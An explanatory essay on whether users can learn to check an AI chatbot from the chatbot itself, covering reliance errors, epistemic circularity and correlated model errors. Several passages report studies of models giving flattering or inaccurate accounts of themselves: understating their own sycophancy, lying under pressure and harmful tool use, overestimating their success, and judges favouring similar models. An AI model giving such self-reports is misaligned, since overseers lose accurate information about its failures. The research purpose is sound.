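# Learning to supervise an AI model from the model itself

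## What it means for a model to teach its own supervision

Supervising an AI model means checking its output and deciding whether to accept, correct or reject it. A lawyer who looks up the cases cited in a machine-drafted brief is supervising a model, and so is a parent who wonders whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a children's medicine. Most people use these models through chatbots like ChatGPT. These chatbots run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text that produce fluent answers to almost any request. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of American adults now use chatbots, and roughly one in four use them daily. Some users learn how to use a chatbot, and when to doubt it, by asking the chatbot itself. This might make them better at catching its errors, but it might also leave them dependent on the model and mistaken about when to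 trust it.

### An ordinary case

A bookkeeper using ChatGPT for the first time can paste in a first message from OpenAI's beginner's page, *Getting started with ChatGPT* (2026). In it, she describes her job and asks ChatGPT for five things it could do for her right now, with a prompt (a typed instruction) for each. She then refines the reply with follow-up questions.

Suppose she follows up by asking when she should double-check the answers, and the reply matches OpenAI's own published advice. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* recommends verifying quotes, data, technical information and references to outside documents, and warns that the model may express high confidence in a wrong answer. OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use of AI* (2026) adds that users should check critical facts against trusted sources and consult a qualified expert about legal, medical and financial decisions.

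This is sensible advice, but she can't use it to tell which particular answers are wrong. An hour later she asks ChatGPT for a filing deadline and it gives her a date. OpenAI lists dates among the things the model can get wrong, so the advice applies to this date, but also to every other date she will receive that month, and most of those may be correct. If she checks everything, the chatbot saves her little time. If she checks only what looks odd, she depends on a sense of oddness that nobody has trained. If she asks ChatGPT whether the date is right, she relies on a source to establish its own reliability, which philosophers call epistemic circularity.

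Besides explaining how to use it, the model can give feedback on the user's practice and grade the result. OpenAI's AI Foundations course combines several of these functions, and OpenAI (2025) describes ChatGPT in the course as "the tutor, the practice space, and the feedback loop".

An explanation has to be right about where the model fails in general, while feedback has to be right about a particular case. If the bookkeeper finds two of the three errors in a summary that ChatGPT wrote, useful feedback would point out the third, but it has to come from the same model that made the error. Grading is difficult for the same reason, and an employer may rely on the grade without ever seeing the work. It also matters which skill the grade measures. *Use Me Wisely* (2025), for example, raises the possibility that the language model could automate the assessment of users' prompts, but someone can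 write excellent prompts and still accept the model's answers without checking them.

Learning to judge a model also differs from learning a subject from it. A student who practises French with a chatbot learns about French, and she can check what she learns with a French speaker or a grammar book. The bookkeeper needs to learn about ChatGPT itself, specifically on which tasks it makes mistakes and what its wrong answers look like. The two kinds of knowledge help each other, since a tax specialist will notice a false statement about tax that a beginner would miss. But a student can improve her French for a year without learning any more about when the chatbot makes mistakes.

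### Average trust and case-by-case judgement

Judging a model well involves two abilities that are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely someone's average confidence matches how often they (or the model they trust) are right. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, case by case.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 10 of them are wrong. A user has learned, correctly, that the model errs about one time in ten, so she doubts 10 answers. Her average level of trust matches the model's accuracy, but she can't tell which answers are wrong and chooses the 10 at random. On average, she catches one error and doubts nine correct answers. About a third of the time, she catches no errors at all. The 90 answers she accepts contain nine errors on average, which is the same error rate as in the original 100.

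Researchers often apply a stricter test of calibration that compares confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence. The random doubter fails this test because nine out of ten of the answers she dismisses are correct. A user who feels 90% sure of every answer passes it, but she has no basis for checking one answer before another. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point about models. A model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not discriminate between right and wrong answers.

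The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured AUC for people and models on the same questions. Participants read a chatbot's answer with its explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Their AUC was about 0.59 to 0.60, barely better than guessing. The models' internal confidence, which participants could not see, scored 0.75 to 0.78. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o) are all old by now, and most participants had no special knowledge of the multiple-choice topics, so the exact figures will not carry over to an expert using a current system. More relevant to teaching, the same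 experiments found that longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

Yona and colleagues simulated how many correct answers are lost when a model is poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The simulated model errs on 25% of questions and withholds its least confident answers until only 5% of the rest are wrong. With an AUC of 0.71, it has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUC of 0.85 it loses about 28%, and the loss falls below 5% only once the AUC reaches about 0.95. The same arithmetic applies to a person screening the model's answers, and someone with an AUC near 0.6 would lose even more correct answers.

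### Two ways to be wrong about a model

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. The most basic scheme in that literature classifies each case by whether the model was right and whether the user followed its advice.

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
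| **Model is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

Overreliance is accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe behavior, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that reliance differs from trust, which is an attitude. A user who distrusts a chatbot may still paste in its answer when short of time.

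In this scheme, a lesson that consists only of warnings makes people reject more answers. Unless it also helps them choose which ones to reject, they reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. The table below gives the average result for four users, using the earlier example of 100 answers with 10 errors.

| User | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Errors among accepted answers |
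|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| Doubts 10 at random | 9 | 9 | 10% |
| Doubts 30 at random, after a warning | 7 | 27 | 10% |
| Doubts 10 and finds 7 of the errors | 3 | 3 | 3.3% |

The warning reduced overreliance from nine cases to seven, but the user also rejects 18 more right answers, and the answers she accepts are no more reliable than before. A study that counted only accepted errors would miss both problems and report a success. The user in the last row doubts answers no more often than the user in the second row, but more of the answers she doubts are wrong.

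The trade is sometimes worth making. If a user doubts an answer and checks a reference book, underreliance only takes a few minutes of her time, and she should probably look up every drug dose anyway. Underreliance does more harm when she drops the answer or substitutes her own. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who departed from the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

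Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise, measures the two quantities separately. Sensitivity is how well a person tells the cases apart, and response bias is how ready they are in general to say yes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, built a model of this kind to explain more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfake videos. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Berger and colleagues conclude that people discriminated poorly and also used the advice too little. It would therefore have been a mistake for them to become more suspicious of the AI. However, these systems mostly classified images and short texts,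 and people who ask a chatbot about something they know nothing about have no initial answer to keep.

Two things complicate any count of this sort. First, a person may accept a right answer because she already believed it, in which case her acceptance is not evidence of how she judges the model. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recorded the participant's own answer before showing the AI's advice. The second complication is peculiar to chatbots, whose long replies can be right in most places and wrong in one. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that users may accept some parts of a reply and not others. Treating each reply as wholly accepted or rejected is therefore a simplification, but a workable one when answers are short and the correct answer is known.

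### The hopeful and the worried answer

The first argument for letting the model teach is that it is accessible. A chatbot is available when a question comes up, and it will explain the same point repeatedly in simpler words. People who would be embarrassed to ask a colleague may ask it. Interviewees in the United States and India told CNTI, a news and technology research centre, that they value chatbots for being encouraging and never judging them. A chatbot can also draw on more published writing about how language models work and fail than most human instructors have read, and it can set exercises based on the learner's job.

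A better argument than convenience is that the model may have information its users lack, as it would if its internal confidence scored 0.75 at separating right answers from wrong ones and its readers scored 0.6. Steyvers and colleagues selected explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", and found that readers' calibration and discrimination both improved. According to the analysis in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), people may make better decisions with a less accurate AI than with a more accurate one if the less accurate AI's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. But a hedge only informs readers about the answer it accompanies. To teach them supervision, the model must give them something they can use to judge later answers that have no hedge.

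The worry is that the model being checked is also the teacher. Suppose a model regularly misreads a certain kind of table and nothing in its training reflects this. It will misread the bookkeeper's table and also leave that kind of table out of its lesson on what to check, so the lesson won't prepare her to catch the error. This can happen without any deceit, and a friendlier or more patient model would leave out the same thing.

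How the model teaches is also a concern. Teaching is largely explanation, and longer explanations raised people's confidence in a chatbot without helping them judge it. Weeks of clear and mostly correct lessons could plausibly do the same on a larger scale. Ibrahim and colleagues identify fluent, confident wording and sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, as causes of overreliance. *Who's the Leader?* (2025) observed novices debugging machine-learning code with ChatGPT, which guided them poorly because it was agreeable and did not firmly correct their mistaken ideas about the task. Better models may not remove the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the remaining errors become harder to detect as the surrounding output becomes more convincing.

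Both answers could be partly right, for different models and learners. Which one fits a given case depends on how accurately the model can describe its own failures, and on whether people who hear the description catch more errors without also rejecting more good answers.

### Which evidence bears on the question

A direct test would randomly assign people to learn from the model, learn from another teacher, or have no lesson. Everyone would then judge new answers from the model without its help, and do so again some weeks later. Some of the answers would be wrong. The researchers would count overreliance and underreliance separately. Most existing studies include one or two parts of this design.

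Philosophical work on sources used as evidence of their own reliability can establish whether a model could in principle teach people to supervise it, and what would have to be true for that to work. Researchers can measure how often a particular chatbot misdescribes itself by comparing its account of its weak points with its actual results. A good score would mean that what the model teaches about itself is true, but people would still have to learn it. Classroom studies of tutoring systems, which follow a learner's steps on a task and give hints and feedback, can show whether a machine can teach people to use help sensibly and judge their own knowledge. Those systems usually worked from a built-in answer model, so students seldom had to catch the tutor's mistakes.

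Laboratory experiments with known errors measure supervision directly. Their weakness is realism. Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used lay participants and 7 used a simulated AI. Experiments also differ in what they record. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) separates scepticism, verification and reliance when it compares earlier studies, which matters because a person can report doubts, check nothing and still accept the answer. By adding a lesson about AI in general or about one model's failure patterns (the kinds of task on which it is often wrong), experimenters can show whether instruction changes behaviour and which of the two errors it changes.

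To measure whether people have come to depend on AI help, researchers need to test them after it is removed. Such a test shows how much skill they retain, but a supervisor needs more than skill at the task. Existing courses show what companies teach and to whom. Their completion figures and certificates don't show whether graduates catch more errors. Finding that out requires comparing graduates with similar people who did not take the course, on a test that the model did not grade.

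## Theory: whether a source can teach people to check it

If the bookkeeper asks ChatGPT whether the filing date it gave her is right and it says yes, it is hard to say what she has learned. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought it ridiculous to test a man's honesty by asking him whether he was honest. *Epistemic Circularity*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a liar would give the same answer as an honest man. Relying on a chatbot to teach people how to check it looks like a version of the same mistake, though philosophers disagree about what the mistake is, and some of their accounts allow that a source can tell people something useful about itself.

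### Circular support

William Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asked how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The simplest way is to collect a track record. One person looks out of the window and believes there is a goldfinch outside, a second person looks and sees the goldfinch, and they repeat this for many beliefs. Suppose 97% turn out true. The argument that perception is therefore reliable does not include its conclusion among its premises, but it still depends on perception, because the second person used her eyes to check the first person's beliefs. Using a camera would not remove this dependence, because somebody has to look at the photograph.

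Alston finds only a limited fault in such arguments. If seeing a goldfinch gives a person good grounds to believe it is there, and she doesn't first need grounds for trusting her eyes, then she has good grounds for every premise, and the premises support the conclusion. The argument fails only with someone who actually doubts her eyes, because she will also doubt the premises. In later work quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston conceded that this offers little reassurance. A crystal-ball gazer can claim just as truly that if the ball is reliable, its record will show it.

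Much of the sympathy for circular arguments comes from cases where no other kind is available. Alston calls a source basic when any otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to draw on that source, and he finds it plausible that perception and memory are basic. A chatbot is not basic, because the bookkeeper can look up the filing date on the tax authority's website without relying on ChatGPT. She therefore has less excuse for trusting a chatbot on circular grounds than for trusting her own eyes that way.

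### Reading the gauge again

Jonathan Vogel published the best-known example of the problem in 2000. Roxanne's car has an accurate fuel gauge, but she has no evidence about whether it is accurate. One morning the gauge reads full, so she believes that the tank is full. She compares this belief with the reading and concludes that the gauge was right this time. She does the same every day for ten days, whatever the reading, without ever looking in the tank. She then infers from the ten correct readings that the gauge is reliable.

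Vogel called this bootstrapping and used it to argue against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's gauge and eyesight are in fact reliable, so reliabilists seem to have to accept every step of her reasoning. Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* shows that the fault does not lie in generalising from a few cases. If Roxanne knew beforehand that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, she could "prove" it right with a single look.

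Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends well beyond reliabilism. Any theory permits Roxanne's bootstrapping if it allows a source to give her knowledge before she knows that the source is reliable. A theory could instead require her to establish the gauge's reliability first, but she would need another source to do that, and would have to establish that source's reliability first, and so on. James Van Cleve concluded that a theory that rules out bootstrapping will lead to scepticism, the view that people know little or nothing.

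*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* (Steup, 2013) argues that nobody can defend the reliability of memory without using memory, and that the same is true of every other faculty. This is the main reason for thinking that some circular support is unavoidable and harmless. Steup still thinks it dogmatic to trust a witness solely because the witness claims to be reliable. But when a witness has given a long and detailed account, Steup considers it legitimate to use that account to judge him critically.

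Chatbots supply a great deal of testimony, which people can check for contradictions. If a bookkeeper asks for the filing date in five fresh conversations and gets three different dates, she has learned from the model alone that some of its answers are wrong. This only works for errors that vary. A model that learned last year's deadline may give the same wrong date five times. Alvin Goldman made a similar point about eyesight, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Contradictions would expose eyes that failed at random, but might not expose eyes that failed systematically.

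Other philosophers, including Peter Markie and James Pryor, hold that the only thing wrong with circular arguments is that they can't persuade a doubter. Roxanne's case is hard to fit with this view, because nobody in the story doubts the gauge. She doesn't know whether it works, and after ten days of reading it she still doesn't seem to know.

Titelbaum's diagnosis fits her better. Before her first reading, Roxanne could predict that she would score every reading as a match. Her procedure could support the gauge but never count against it, which Titelbaum calls a "no-lose investigation". He compares it to a king who tries to find out whether a jester is a ladies' man by ordering him to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if he has any and convincing inventions if he hasn't. Even if the stories are all true, the king learns nothing by listening to them.

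The bookkeeper can apply the same test to any check she is considering by first asking what result would show that the model was wrong. Asking ChatGPT to review its own answer can produce such a result, since chatbots sometimes withdraw an answer when asked to look again. But if the model cannot recognise an error, the review will come out the same way as it would for a correct answer.

Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, distinguishes bootstrapping from a more direct procedure that comes closer to asking a chatbot about itself. Raymond is visiting an island of knights, who answer every question correctly, knaves, who answer every question incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?", and the stranger says yes. Knights and knaves always answer yes to this question, and fools do so half the time. If Raymond initially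 thought the three types equally likely, the probability that the stranger is a knight rises from 33% to 40%, and so does the probability that the stranger is a knave.

Barnett argues, with qualifications, that there is nothing especially wrong with believing a source about its own reliability. Raymond's mistake is believing an unverified stranger at all. On this view, someone with independent reasons to trust a chatbot on a range of subjects can also believe its description of its weaknesses, provided that her reasons extend to that subject. They may not, because a model can know tax law well and still misjudge which tax questions it gets wrong.

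When a chatbot teaches people about itself, it mostly admits weaknesses, and people tend to believe admissions. But an admission is informative only if a model with different weaknesses would have made a different one. A company can train every model it releases to give the same warning about dates and quotations. The warning may be true of all of them, but users can't learn from it how the models differ.

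### What a novice can know about an expert

People often judge sources they don't understand. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no time to become an expert herself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising for her to try to settle the question on her own, since training gives the experts a large advantage. Goldman instead lists five kinds of evidence about the experts. The right-hand column below describes what happens to each kind when the expert is a chatbot that is also teaching the novice how to judge it.

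| Evidence | With two human experts | When the expert is also the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | The novice watches which expert can answer the other's objections | She has no opponent to watch unless she brings one in |
| Agreement | She counts the other experts on each side | It helps only if the others would catch some of the model's errors |
| Ratings and credentials | She relies on people who have examined the expert | It survives if outsiders set and mark the examination |
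| Interests and bias | She discounts an expert who has a reason to mislead | It survives, since she can see who sells the product |
| Track record | She compares past claims with what happened | It survives if something other than the model does the marking |

Of the evidence a novice can use to judge an expert, arguments lose the most value when the expert is a chatbot. Goldman allows that a novice who can't follow a debate may still notice that one expert has an answer to every objection while the other has none. But he warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. Chatbots reply quickly and smoothly whether or not they are right. A user can ask the chatbot to argue the opposite case, but then both sides of the debate come from the same source.

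People can use evidence about a source's interests without any expertise. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports that non-profit organisations sponsored, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies sponsored. A company that sells a chatbot and also writes the course on when to trust it has a comparable interest. That is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the course is wrong. Outside ratings also remain useful, but they mostly describe a model's average performance, so they help with calibration more than with discrimination.

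Agreement is the most deceptive of the five. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers who agree with him add nothing to his word, even if he is usually right. What matters is whether the second source is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong:

P(second agrees | first is right) > P(second agrees | first is wrong)

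Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on some type of question, and the user asks each question again in a new conversation. If the model repeats 95% of its answers, whether right or wrong, a repeated answer still has a 90% chance of being right. If it repeats only 60% of its wrong answers but still 95% of its right ones, the chance rises to about 93%. In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's general principle about dependent sources is not always true and that Goldman's formal argument makes an illegitimate assumption. The calculation here doesn't need a general principle, because it starts from how often the model repeats its right and wrong answers.

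Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. He argues that a novice who couldn't have answered a question herself can often tell later whether the expert was right, because many answers become easy to check. In 2001, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anybody there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a driver who could never have diagnosed the engine can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked.

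A record that the model has graded itself has the same problem as Roxanne's record. Even an honest record is incomplete, because some errors are easier to discover than others. The bookkeeper will find out about a wrong filing date when the penalty notice arrives. But she may never find out that a summary of a contract left out a clause, in which case she will remember the summary as a success.

### Results that come from outside the model

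Roxanne's check could not have shown that her gauge was wrong. She needed a separate measurement, such as a dipstick. Even if the gauge's maker, an interested party, had suggested the dipstick, it would still have measured the fuel. Similarly, people can learn a method of checking from a chatbot without trusting the chatbot about what the method will find. If it advises the bookkeeper to add up the column in a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet calculates the total. A programmer can run the model's code to see whether it crashes, and a lawyer can search the court's records for a case the model cited. Each of these checks can show that the model is wrong.

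Each of these checks covers only some errors. Running a program doesn't show that it does what the client wanted, and a real court case may not support the point for which the model cited it. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) discusses this problem for software that AI models write, defend and test for weaknesses. In his account, automatic code analysers and mathematical proofs of correctness independently check for the classes of fault they cover. But a program can meet its specification and still be wrong if the specification is mistaken. There is no quick outside check for much of what people ask chatbots, such as whether a letter is tactful or a business plan sensible.

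Users can also easily end up relying on the model to check its own work. If it writes the tests for code it wrote, the tests may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. If it summarises a source it cited, the user is still reading the model's output and not the source. Ghanem adds that a person who sees the machine's verdict before forming her own view is no longer independent of it. Someone checking a total, for example, would do better to estimate it before looking at the model's figure.

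Even with a method of checking, the bookkeeper has to decide which answers to check. If she uses the list of weak points that ChatGPT gave her, she depends on the model again.

### Failing in different places

Engineers met this problem when they tried to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program. If the teams' mistakes were unrelated, two programs would seldom fail on the same input. Eckhardt and Lee built a mathematical model of why they do, and Ghanem adapts it to a pair consisting of a producer and a checker. Let b(x) be the probability that the producer makes an error on task x, and t(x) the probability that the checker misses an error there. If chance alone decides the outcomes once the task is given, the proportion of tasks on which an error escapes is

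average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when tasks that are hard for the producer are also hard for the checker. In an invented example, half the tasks are ordinary, half are awkward, and two checkers have the same average skill.

| | Ordinary tasks | Awkward tasks | Average | Escaped errors per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate | 2% | 18% | 10% | |
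| Ann's miss rate | 10% | 70% | 40% | 6.4 |
| Ben's miss rate | 70% | 10% | 40% | 1.6 |

Multiplying the averages gives 4 escaped errors per 100 tasks. Ann lets through 6.4 because she has the most trouble checking the tasks on which the model makes the most errors. Ben lets through only 1.6 because he has trouble with other tasks. If an employer tested both of them on errors spread evenly over the tasks, they would get the same score. Ghanem proposes measuring the difference by dividing the observed escape rate by the rate expected if the checker's misses were independent of the model's errors. The ratio is 1.6 for Ann and 0.4 for Ben.

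Separate authorship does not guarantee independence. Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that people had written independently to one specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Language models trained on much of the same text have more in common than those programmers did. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable to attack and that the models made broadly the same errors. He still treats it as a hypothesis that models from one family fail together when they write, defend and test the same software, because nobody has measured all three roles at once.

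A user who knows a model's weak points only from the model may become like Ann, though knowing her own subject could still make her like Ben.

Learning about one company's model from another company's model might seem to solve this. How far it does depends on how similar their mistakes are, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured that. Raw agreement is misleading, since two models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. The usual correction takes the agreement above that level as a share of the most there could be:

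(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agree in this sense on 91% of questions, the score is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. They then fail together on 5.5% of questions, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Goel and colleagues refined the formula into CAPA, which doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. A score of zero means that two models agree no more than independent ones would, and higher scores mean more similar mistakes.

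Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions, then compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. These models are now well out of date, and most people don't ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, so the trend may not have continued. If it has, switching from one leading model to another gives people a less independent source than it used to.

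Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them (an average correlation of 0.84). Accuracy explains part of this, since accurate models resemble accurate judges, but after controlling for it the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version, the small model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A course that uses one model to mark exercises about another could have the same bias.

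The same paper also has a more hopeful result, which shows that a learner can outperform a teacher who is often wrong. Stronger models trained on answers from weaker models that had specialised in the task raised their average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their teachers' 79.2%. They improved most on tasks where they and their teachers had initially made different mistakes. These students were language models that learned by copying answers, so the result is at best an analogy for a person learning to supervise.

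### When a partial lesson helps

A lesson that describes only some of a model's errors can still be worth having, provided that it doesn't make people careless about the others. Imagine a user who catches 40% of all the model's errors before the lesson. The lesson describes certain kinds of error, and these kinds make up a share s of the total. Afterwards she catches 80% of the errors of the described kinds. But she has also come to trust the model more, perhaps because it was so frank about its weaknesses, and she catches only 20% of the rest. Her new catch rate is

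0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.6s

This exceeds the original 0.4 only if s is greater than one third.

| Share of errors the lesson describes | Catch rate after the lesson | Missed errors per 100 (60 before the lesson) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 68 |
| 33.3% | 40% | 60 |
| 50% | 50% | 50 |
| 80% | 68% | 32 |

When the lesson describes half the errors, it cuts total misses from 60 to 50. Misses of the described kinds fall from 30 to 10, but misses of the other kinds rise from 30 to 40. If an error of an undescribed kind does more than twice as much harm as one of a described kind, the lesson leaves the user worse off. A test that drew all its questions from the lesson would show her catch rate doubling from 40% to 80%, but would not measure the rise in misses of the other kinds.

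The figure of one third depends on how much her vigilance drops. If she still catches 30% of the undescribed errors, the lesson has to cover only a fifth of all errors to break even. If her vigilance doesn't drop at all, any coverage helps. These numbers are all invented, and they leave out any change in underreliance.

Coverage can also shrink after the lesson, because developers are more likely to fix the errors they know about, and those are the errors a lesson is likely to describe. Suppose the lesson covers 50 of 100 errors and an update then removes 25 of those 50. The lesson now covers 25 of the remaining 75 errors, or one third. The model has improved, but the user now catches 40% of its errors, the same share as before the lesson.

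Measuring how much a model's account of itself covers requires tests of models. But a user can get a rough estimate by picking some answers at random and looking them up elsewhere, including ones that the lesson gave her no reason to doubt. If she checks 200 answers, finds 20 errors and recognises only 5 from the lesson, its coverage is around 25%, which is too low in this example. Twenty errors is a small sample, so the true figure could easily be above one third. However, she doesn't rely on the lesson to find the errors, so she can also count the ones it left out.

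## Tests of models: how well a model can describe its own failures

Suppose the bookkeeper asks ChatGPT to write her a lesson about its own weaknesses. The lesson could include general facts about chatbots, for example that they sometimes invent references, and facts about ChatGPT in particular, for example that it makes more mistakes with payroll tax than with sales tax. When she later shows it a real answer, ChatGPT could also estimate the chance that the answer is wrong. A model can learn the general facts from writing about chatbots in its training data. To get the specific facts and the estimate right, it needs information about itself. Researchers can test whether it has this information by comparing its statements with its results.

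### Predicting its own behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) turned this comparison into a prediction test. They measured how often a model did something in different situations, then asked the model to predict those rates. Their nine evaluations cover factual knowledge, sycophancy, discrimination, lying under pressure and other behaviours. They tested six small and medium-sized models and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each of the larger models with and without step-by-step reasoning before it answered.

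One evaluation measures how easily a model gives up a correct answer. The model answers multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects. Whenever it is right, the user insists on a different option, and the researchers record how often the model switches in each subject. They then ask the model how many times out of 100 it would switch in such situations. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, predicted zero for every subject. In the subject that Blandfort and Pawar use as an example, it also predicted zero for "a capable AI assistant". But Llama did switch, and more often in some subjects than in others, so a user could not tell from its predictions where her objections were most likely to sway it.

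Blandfort and Pawar score predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. The score is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 if they are unrelated or if the model predicts the same rate everywhere. When Llama saw the exact questions and objections, its predictions scored 0.20. The average switching rate of the other models, which anyone can calculate without asking Llama anything, scored 0.37.

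The table gives the average over all models and evaluations. Its last column covers accuracy in each academic subject, the evaluation closest to a lesson about weak points.

| Source of the prediction | All evaluations | Accuracy by subject |
|---|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The model about itself, given its results in other situations | 0.19 | 0.10 |
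| A different model (Claude Sonnet 4), given the same results | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| The model about itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model about AI agents in general, given the exact test items | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| The average of other models' predictions about themselves, given the exact test items | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| The average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.83 |

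The models' predictions about themselves were almost useless when they had only a description to go on. Seeing the test items helped, but it helped just as much when the question was about AI agents in general. The difference between the two scores, 0.24 and 0.28, is within the margin of error.

If the models were drawing on knowledge of themselves, their answers should have matched their own behaviour better than other models' behaviour. The correlations were similar, at 0.27 for their own behaviour and 0.25 for other models'. In a smaller comparison, six models, including Llama, predicted Llama's accuracy in each subject, and Llama did worst (0.07, compared with 0.29 to 0.50 for the others). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about AI assistants, but little knowledge of how they differ from other models.

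The larger models were not detectably better at making predictions about themselves from a description. On the four evaluations suitable for comparing them with the smaller models, they scored 0.02 higher, with a margin of error from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. The researchers also used only a low setting for reasoning.

### A flattering bias

The models predicted better results for themselves than for AI agents in general. On six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the rates they predicted for themselves were on average 15 percentage points lower. When they could see the exact test items, the difference was nine points. From a description, they predicted accuracy seven points higher for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the predictions they had committed to in advance.

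A model's prediction of its own behavior can be more flattering than its prediction for AI agents in general and still be more accurate. In one evaluation, an exam awards extra points for choosing an option that the model believes to be wrong. Given a description of this evaluation, the models overestimated how often AI agents in general would choose that option by 31 percentage points, but underestimated their own rate by only two. On an evaluation of harmful tool use under pressure, however, they underestimated their own rate by 42 points.

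Describing the bad behaviour more explicitly sometimes made the answers more flattering. When the researchers explained that the bad behaviour in the exam test was choosing a wrong answer to get points, one Gemini model's average prediction for itself fell from 75% to zero. A user who names the exact failure she is worried about may therefore get a more reassuring answer than one who asks vaguely. Blandfort and Pawar suggest asking the model about AI agents in general, since this removes much of the understatement and predicts the model's behaviour at least as well as asking it about itself.

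The same gap appears when models describe their own character. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite traits, such as competent and incompetent. They observe that the models' tendency to invent facts undermines their claims to precision, and that their sycophancy complicates their claims to kindness. They regard the ratings as products of the same training that shapes the models' behaviour, not as neutral measurements.

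### Predicting success on a task

A lesson about a model's weak points is mostly about competence, which is easiest to study on tasks where a computer can check the work. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) used programming tasks. In its first experiment, GPT, Claude and Llama models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short tasks and, separately, attempted them. Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, although the instructions warned that a failure would be a very costly mistake. Most were still better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they could not. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to make this distinction better, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

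The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. A model received nine job offers in a row, each paying $1 for a correct program and costing $1 for an incorrect one, and it could decline any of them. Each job had a 50% chance of being within the model's ability, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. After each job it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded. Over 512 sequences, GPT-4.1 remained overconfident and earned roughly nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the jobs by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. It earned more because it became choosier, not because it got better at telling which jobs it could do, though its estimates were already better than chance. No model fully learned from its failures, since all of them still predicted success on more than half the jobs after failing about half the time.

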